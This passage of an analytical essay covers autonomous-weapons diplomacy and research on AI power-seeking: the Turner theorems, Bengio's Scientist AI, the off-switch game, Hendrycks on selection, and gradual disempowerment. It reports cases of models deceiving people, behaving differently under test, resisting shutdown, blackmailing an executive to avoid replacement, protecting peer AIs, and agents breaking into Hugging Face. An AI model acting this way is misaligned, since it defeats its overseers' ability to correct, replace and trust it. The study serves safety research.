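However, governments rarely bind themselves so tightly. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban the weapons, and a defence secretary can change it without Congress's approval. The European Union's AI Act restricts police use of face recognition in public places but exempts military, defence and national security uses. In China, even a strict law would offer little protection because the courts are not independent.

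A government that fears a rival has another reason to hesitate before forbidding its army to use autonomous weapons, because if it acts alone, its soldiers may face them without having any of their own. This is the realist objection on a smaller scale, and it is why campaigners want a treaty.

### The talks in Geneva

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for 13 years. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on arms that cause excessive suffering or harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal.

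On 21 November 2026, after five days of talks and a night of bargaining, the participants agreed to start drafting an international instrument. The conference chair, Julien Thöni, said that 128 states had agreed to work on it over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). They did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). A diplomat from a country that favours new laws said the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

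The United States and Russia both resisted binding rules, but their positions differed. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Russia's opposition did much to weaken the final text. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) describes a split between the majority and the countries that have the technology. The same split is why no nuclear power has joined the nuclear ban treaty.

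The majority could negotiate a treaty in another forum where no country has a veto. Campaigners against landmines did this in 1997, and most countries joined. But the United States, Russia and China did not, and five European countries that border Russia have recently withdrawn because they want landmines for their defence.

Meanwhile the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone efforts together. DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that a memo dated 30 November, nine days after the Geneva decision, sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to start work. If both schedules hold, it will have been operating for more than a year when the drafters in Geneva are due to finish. By 2028 the United States will have more officers, contractors and equipment that depend on autonomy,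 and more to lose from a strict rule. The command's existence doesn't prove that the Pentagon will let machines kill on their own, since people can pilot drones remotely.

### A ban that held and a ban that failed

Earlier bans give some idea of what a rule on autonomous weapons would need. In 1995 the same Geneva convention gained a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently. The United States was developing several such weapons, and a Chinese company was already offering one for sale. The protocol has no inspectors, but no army is known to have used such lasers widely since.

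Armies gave up little by accepting the protocol against blinding laser weapons. They have many other ways to put a soldier out of action, and the protocol still lets them use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and disable sensors, even if these sometimes injure someone's eyes. Most people also found deliberate blinding repugnant, so an army that blinded large numbers of soldiers would have struggled to justify it.

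The rule on submarines fared much worse. A 1936 protocol, accepted by Britain, Germany, Japan and the United States, barred a submarine from sinking a merchant ship until it had brought the passengers and crew to safety. But a submarine is effective because it is hidden, and one that surfaces to give a warning is slow, fragile and easy to ram or shoot. After war began in 1939, Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio, which made giving a warning even more dangerous. Germany abandoned the rule step by step within a year. The United States had gone to war in 1917 largely over unrestricted submarine warfare, yet it ordered the same against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

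| | Blinding lasers | Submarine attacks on merchant ships | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from breaking the rule | Small | Very large | Large, especially where the enemy jams radio signals |
| Permitted alternative | Other lasers and ordinary weapons | Surfacing first, at great risk | Weapons with a human operator |
| Evidence of a violation | Distinctive eye injuries | Ships sunk without warning | Often none outside the software |
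| Outcome | Held so far | Collapsed in wartime | No binding rule yet |

The submarine rule failed even though everyone could see when a submarine broke it. In these two cases, military value mattered more than verification. Two cases can't establish a general law, but the countries that withdrew from the landmine treaty also kept its rule until they thought they needed the weapon.

### What this means for AI weapons

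Autonomous weapons look more like submarines than like blinding lasers. A drone with a human operator needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam, while a drone that picks its own target can keep going without one. Requiring human approval for each attack therefore takes away the weapon's advantage when an army needs it most, just as the duty to surface did for submarines. Waiting for approval also slows the weapon down, which is a disadvantage in what Scharre calls an "arms race in speed".

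Verification is harder than it was for lasers or submarines. Two drones may differ only in a few lines of code that determine whether they wait for an operator's approval, and an army could change that code just before a battle. Inspectors may not be able to tell from a wreck which version the drone was running. States could require each weapon to keep a tamper-proof record of who approved an attack, but other countries could check the record only if its owner handed it over.

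A narrower rule has better prospects, because no navy will give up the guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles when no human could react in time. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people, along with those whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and restricting the rest. Like the laser protocol, this would forbid what people find most repugnant and still allow many useful applications. But drones that target soldiers have also become very useful. A ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons would be easier to maintain, since few leaders want to give up that decision and a machine's mistake could destroy their own country.

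Surveillance needs different treatment from weapons. An army may refrain from using a weapon because its enemy could retaliate with the same one, but a government that watches its own citizens faces no such retaliation, and foreign inspectors would have almost no way of detecting the surveillance. The Geneva talks don't cover it. The people under surveillance have the strongest reason to enforce a limit, and they need courts, legislators and journalists who can discover what the government is doing. The limit has to be in force before the surveillance begins, because a government that can profile all its opponents is well placed to prevent them from passing one.

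## Building AI systems that do not seek power

Rules about weapons and surveillance restrict how people use AI but leave the systems unchanged. A developer that no longer had to outdo its rivals could also change what it builds. Companies now compete to sell agents that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. Some researchers want to replace these agents with systems that have less reason to gain resources or resist their operators.

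### Why a system might seek power

Money, computing power and staying in operation help with almost any task. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes two ways training could lead AI systems to seek them. Models first learn to imitate human writing, which is full of people trying to survive and control their circumstances. Reinforcement learning then makes any behaviour that earned a high score more likely, even if nobody intended it.

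Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that the incentive can arise without any imitation of people. They studied Markov decision processes, simplified worlds in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and gets a reward in each. They define the power of a state s as

power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of (V(s) − R(s))

where R(s) is the reward in s, V(s) is the largest total reward the agent can collect from s onwards, and γ, between 0 and 1, is how much it values later rewards. The average covers many possible reward functions, so an agent has power if it is well placed whatever its goal is.

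Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state permanently, so its power is the average reward of that state, 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either can take the higher of two rewards, which averages 2/3. An agent that can choose among ten states has a power of 10/11.

The main theorems compare actions across all the ways of shuffling any set of rewards among states. If one action leaves open all the possibilities that another does, apart from a relabelling of the states, plus others, the first tends to be best in more of the shuffles. For example, suppose an agent cares only about its long-run average reward and can end up either shut down or in any of 1,000 other states. If all the rewards differ, shutting down is best in only one of every 1,001 shuffles.

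The proof covers agents that always act optimally and can see the whole state of a finite world, which no real system does. Turner and colleagues expected the conclusions to hold more widely, and *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the theory to learned policies. A bigger limitation is that the theorem gives every shuffle of the rewards equal weight, while developers try to choose good rewards. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but think that rewards without bad incentives may be hard to specify.

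*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the theorem falls far short of showing that AI would disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent might likewise value its options without valuing them above everything else. Thorstad also argues that counting the shuffles that favour an outcome proves little. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 9,000 states and the rest of the world has 1,000, the same reasoning implies that 90 per cent of shuffles favour going to Dreamland.

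This is a good objection to treating the theorem as a forecast. It is a weaker argument that real systems are safe, because their safety depends on what training teaches them. Thorstad's evidence on this is that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, refused when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. But a model that gives the right answer in conversation may still act differently when a task rewards it for doing so, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

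### What models have done

The experimental evidence has grown since 2025. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which models deceived people, changed their behaviour when they recognised that they were being tested, or resisted shutdown while a task was unfinished. In one of Anthropic's 2025 tests, models read a fictional company's emails and learned that an executive planned to replace them. Many tried to blackmail the executive. *AI Safety* (2026) discusses "peer preservation", in which a model breaks safety rules to protect other AI systems.

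Peer preservation doesn't obviously help a model with its task, so it looks more like imitation of human loyalty than a calculated step towards a goal. Developers would need to change how models learn from text if imitation is the cause, or change reinforcement learning if reward is the cause.

Neither these tests nor the break-in at Hugging Face showed a system pursuing lasting control over people. The researchers who ran the blackmail test deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being replaced. A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave better or worse than it otherwise would.

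### Three alternatives to the general agent

| Design | Input | Training aim | Output | What users give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | Statements labelled as observations or as somebody's claims | Match the probabilities that the evidence supports | A probability, or no answer | A system that carries out tasks by itself |
| Narrow tools and services | Data and requirements for one kind of task | Do that task well | A prediction, design or proof | One product for everything |
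| Correctable agents | Instructions, including orders to stop | Finish tasks and obey such orders | Actions | Speed, when the agent waits for approval |

Bengio's Scientist AI departs furthest from current practice. The original proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), describes agents as having intelligence, goals and the ability to act. Scientist AI is designed to have intelligence but no goals and very little ability to act. Its world model generates theories that could explain the evidence, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions.

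The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues describes a version built around a single "Predictor":

1. Software rewrites each source as a record of who said what and when. Only things like measurements, proofs and the results of running a program count as facts.
2. The Predictor learns to explain these records. When someone has made a claim, one explanation it must consider is that the claim is true.
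3. Asked a question, it gives a probability. It can also list the intermediate statements behind its answer, with a probability for each, so that people can inspect the reasoning.
4. A separate program, the scaffold, decides whether to release the answer.

Suppose a company says its drug works. Before reading this, the Predictor gives the drug a 20 per cent chance of working. It estimates that the company would say so 90 per cent of the time if the drug worked and 30 per cent of the time if it didn't. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the drug works is now

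(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.43

A model that had only learned to imitate the company would say that the drug works.

Developers also never reward the Predictor for what happens after it answers, or choose between versions of it on that basis. A chatbot that learns from users' approval can score well by flattering them, but the Predictor gains nothing from flattery. It can still predict the effects of its own answers, and the scaffold uses these predictions as a guardrail. It compares the chance of a specified harm if it releases an answer with the chance if it doesn't:

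increase = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

Here p₁ is the chance of harm if the scaffold gives the answer, and p₀ is the chance if it doesn't. The scaffold withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold. If an answer raises the chance of harm from 1 to 3 in 10,000, the increase is 1.1. If it raises the chance from 10 to 12 per cent, the increase is 0.2, although the added risk is a hundred times larger. A threshold of 1 would block the first answer but allow the second, so designers would need a much lower threshold where the chance of harm is already high.

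### How far the safety proof goes

Training might still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of this is at most

C × R

Suppose randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by how far they are from the ideal answers. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million.

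They expect R to be tiny because a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, which is unlikely to happen by chance. They expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards such coordination. Both arguments are reasonable, but nobody has measured either number. R would be especially hard to measure because very few random networks predict well, and even fewer of those would be dangerous. The proof takes only a few lines of algebra if we accept that C has a limit.

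Another difficulty is that an accurate system may not be an honest one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes a true answer from an honest one, which reports the system's best guess. Developers can reward true answers during training but cannot see the system's beliefs, so the system may learn to answer truthfully in training and dishonestly elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Predictor has to spell out its reasoning in statements that affect its score. They concede that this check might miss beliefs the Predictor cannot put into words.

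The proof also excludes honest mistakes, deliberate misuse and any agent that someone builds on top of the Predictor. The last exclusion matters most commercially. In an example from *AI Safety*, a scaffold receives a goal and proposes installing a software patch, and the Predictor estimates the risk. This setup restores much of an agent's usefulness, but the combined system pursues a goal, so the proof doesn't cover it. *AI Safety* therefore recommends using independent checks alongside the Predictor's own estimates.

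A power-seeking actor could also use an honest Predictor, by asking which of several plans for a coup is most likely to succeed. The guardrail might block the answer, but the actor could remove the guardrail.

The design is still at an early stage. Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for the software that rewrites sources, but no finished algorithm. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), the long-term plan is to train the system from scratch, so developers couldn't simply convert their existing models. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build the system, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Anthropic's computing commitments exceed $40 million every four hours. A guardrail for other companies' agents is a more realistic first product, because those companies could add it without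 giving up the agents they sell.

### Narrow tools and correctable agents

Narrow tools are the most mature alternative. AlphaFold, which only predicts the shapes of proteins, has been useful to biologists for years. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed extending this pattern to very advanced AI. Many separate services would each do a bounded job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and people would combine the results.

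*AI and World Models* (2026) proposes an "Engineer AI" that follows established engineering practice. It would discuss requirements with a user, design a device and prove it safe enough. Methods that don't use AI would then check the proof. The proof depends on a model of the world, so these checks can confirm that the conclusion follows from the model but not that the model is right. A bridge design could pass every check and still fail because the model left out a kind of wind.

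Separate services are less convenient than a general agent because someone has to decide what each should do and pass the results along. A company can have another AI do this work, but that AI is then a general agent with the services as its tools. The safety of the arrangement depends on people continuing to do the coordination, which is also the work customers most want to automate.

Correctable agents give up the least, because they still pursue goals. Developers train them to let people stop or redirect them. In 2017 the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used what they called the off-switch game to analyse when an agent would have reason to accept this. Suppose an agent estimates that a planned action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −20. Acting is worth −2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If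 the agent lets the user decide, and the user stops the action only when it would be harmful, the average is 6. An agent that aims to do what its user wants, but is uncertain what that is, should therefore let the user switch it off.

This reason weakens as the agent becomes more confident. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure that the action is good, and the user wrongly stops 5 per cent of good actions. Acting is then worth 9.7 and letting the user decide is worth 9.4, so the agent does better by ignoring the switch. The agent might also be wrong to be so confident. Developers therefore try to train agents to obey a stop order even when they think the order is a mistake.

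Companies already sell agents with some of this training. In its constitution for Claude, for instance, Anthropic tells the model not to undermine legitimate human oversight. The incidents of 2026 show that such training is not yet reliable. Even reliable training would not restrain the people who give the agents orders.

### Whether competition selects against restraint

A customer who can buy an agent that works all night has little reason to pay the same for a system that only gives probabilities. Dan Hendrycks (2023) puts this commercial worry in evolutionary terms in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some spread faster than others, so it is not limited to living things. AI systems meet these conditions because they vary, developers base new models on old ones, and customers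 and rival companies copy the most successful.

Hendrycks then argues that selection favours agents with weaker constraints. An agent told "don't break the law" has fewer options than one told "don't get caught breaking the law", so the second can always do at least as well and will sometimes do better. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives recommendation algorithms as a present-day parallel, since platforms keep whichever version holds users' attention longest.

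A small advantage can be enough for unrestrained agents to become common. If they start at 1 per cent of the total and spread 10 per cent faster than restrained ones in each generation, they make up about half after 48 generations. At one generation every three months, this takes 12 years. Hendrycks expects generations to become much shorter once AI systems design their own successors.

The first two conditions clearly hold, but the third depends on what customers, courts and governments reward. If lawsuits and lost contracts make lawbreaking agents spread more slowly than law-abiding ones, selection favours restraint. People also choose which models to train, so the process is closer to dog breeding than to evolution in the wild. Hendrycks answers that competition leaves developers little choice, but he accepts that enough coordination could stop natural selection from taking over. He also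 defines "selfish" so broadly that an AI that takes over a person's job often counts as selfish whatever its aims. This makes it easier to show that selfish AI will spread than that it will be catastrophic.

The evidence so far on whether competition penalizes restraint is mixed. The Pentagon dropped Claude over two restrictions, which is a fairly clear case of a developer losing business for its restraint. Anthropic did not lose other customers in the same way, but those restrictions affected few of them. A ban on unsupervised work would affect nearly all of them.

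### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control even if every AI system did what it was told. Economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people. For over a century, about 60 per cent of American national income has gone to workers, who are also the consumers companies try to please. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.

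If AI does people's work more cheaply, companies and governments will need them less. A company that insists on human oversight may lose to one that doesn't. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies has less reason to listen to voters, as is true of some oil-rich governments. Each change also makes the next one harder to resist. For example, if the state supports people who have lost their jobs, they become more dependent on a government that needs them less.

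If this argument is right, none of the three alternative designs is sufficient. An honest predictor or an obedient service could replace an official just as well as a power-seeking agent could. People may also hand decisions to AI systems more readily when the systems are safer.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. People who expect to lose their jobs or their say in politics would organise, vote and strike, which could slow or reverse the process long before it was complete. Expecting very powerful AI could itself cause an upheaval, just as a rumour that a bank is failing can cause it to fail.

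Kulveit and colleagues did consider resistance, but expected companies to use their growing wealth to shape policy and opinion. Both sides can find some support in American politics in 2026. Majorities tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast, as Jedlička would expect, but the government has rejected a slowdown. The comparison with oil also has exceptions. Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic, probably because its institutions were strong before the oil money arrived. That suggests protecting people's political power early, while governments still need their work and taxes.

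Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how many major decisions AI systems make, requiring human oversight of critical ones, and taxing AI revenue to support people's participation in important sectors. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to evade them as they become more expensive. They also admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop humans from gradually losing influence to AI.

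### Designs that spread power among users

Another approach is to give many people capable AI, so that no company or government can dominate the rest. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would represent each person's interests in negotiations or politics. A delegate could help someone who has no lawyer or lobbyist. But it is itself an agent, and whoever trains it could bias how it represents millions of people.

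Defensive technology spreads power by making attacks harder. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has argued since 2023 for faster development of technology that protects people without giving anyone control over them, such as secure software, encryption and cleaner indoor air. Better air filters are almost purely defensive, but attackers can also use software that finds security flaws. Anthropic gave defenders a head start by letting selected organisations use Mythos to repair their systems first, but this also let Anthropic decide who received protection.

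Open-weight models take the most control away from their developer, who can't raise the price, read users' conversations or cut anyone off. Independent researchers can also study how the models work. But the developer can't withdraw a dangerous model either. Criminals who download it get the same abilities as hospitals, and anyone with enough chips can train away its refusals.

The danger of open-weight models depends on the kind of attack they enable. If a model helps people write fraudulent emails, millions of defenders with equally good filters can probably cope. But if it helps someone make a pathogen, one attacker may be enough, and defenders would need vaccines and air filters in place beforehand. Open-weight models also give trailing companies a free starting point, which weakens monopolies but keeps more companies competing.

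Spreading power can conflict with building systems that don't seek it. If LawZero published a very capable Predictor, anyone could attach it to a scaffold with a goal of their own and leave out the guardrail. If LawZero kept the weights secret, it would have the kind of exclusive control that open models are meant to prevent.

### What one developer can do alone

A developer can adopt any change if the added trust or avoided accidents outweigh what it gives up. It can train its agents to obey stop orders, give each one access only to the files and accounts it needs, require a person to approve actions that nobody can undo, and use a separate predictor as a guardrail. It can also sell narrow tools to customers who prefer them, as a hospital might for reading scans. A nonprofit such as LawZero can go further and build a system with no goals, since it doesn't depend on sales.

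The changes that remove the most risk also remove the most profitable features, so they need rules that apply to all developers. If one company stopped training agents to work unsupervised for days, its customers could quickly switch to a competitor. They could do the same if it limited reinforcement learning for long tasks or required human approval for important business decisions. A ban on releasing the weights of very capable models would also have to cover every developer able to build them.

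National law could impose most of these rules on domestic companies. Kulveit and colleagues think national law would not be enough for limits on how much of an economy AI may run, because countries that kept people in charge might fall behind those that didn't. A government could still start with its own ministries, where it has no competitors, by requiring a named official to make and explain each decision about a citizen's benefits, taxes or liberty.
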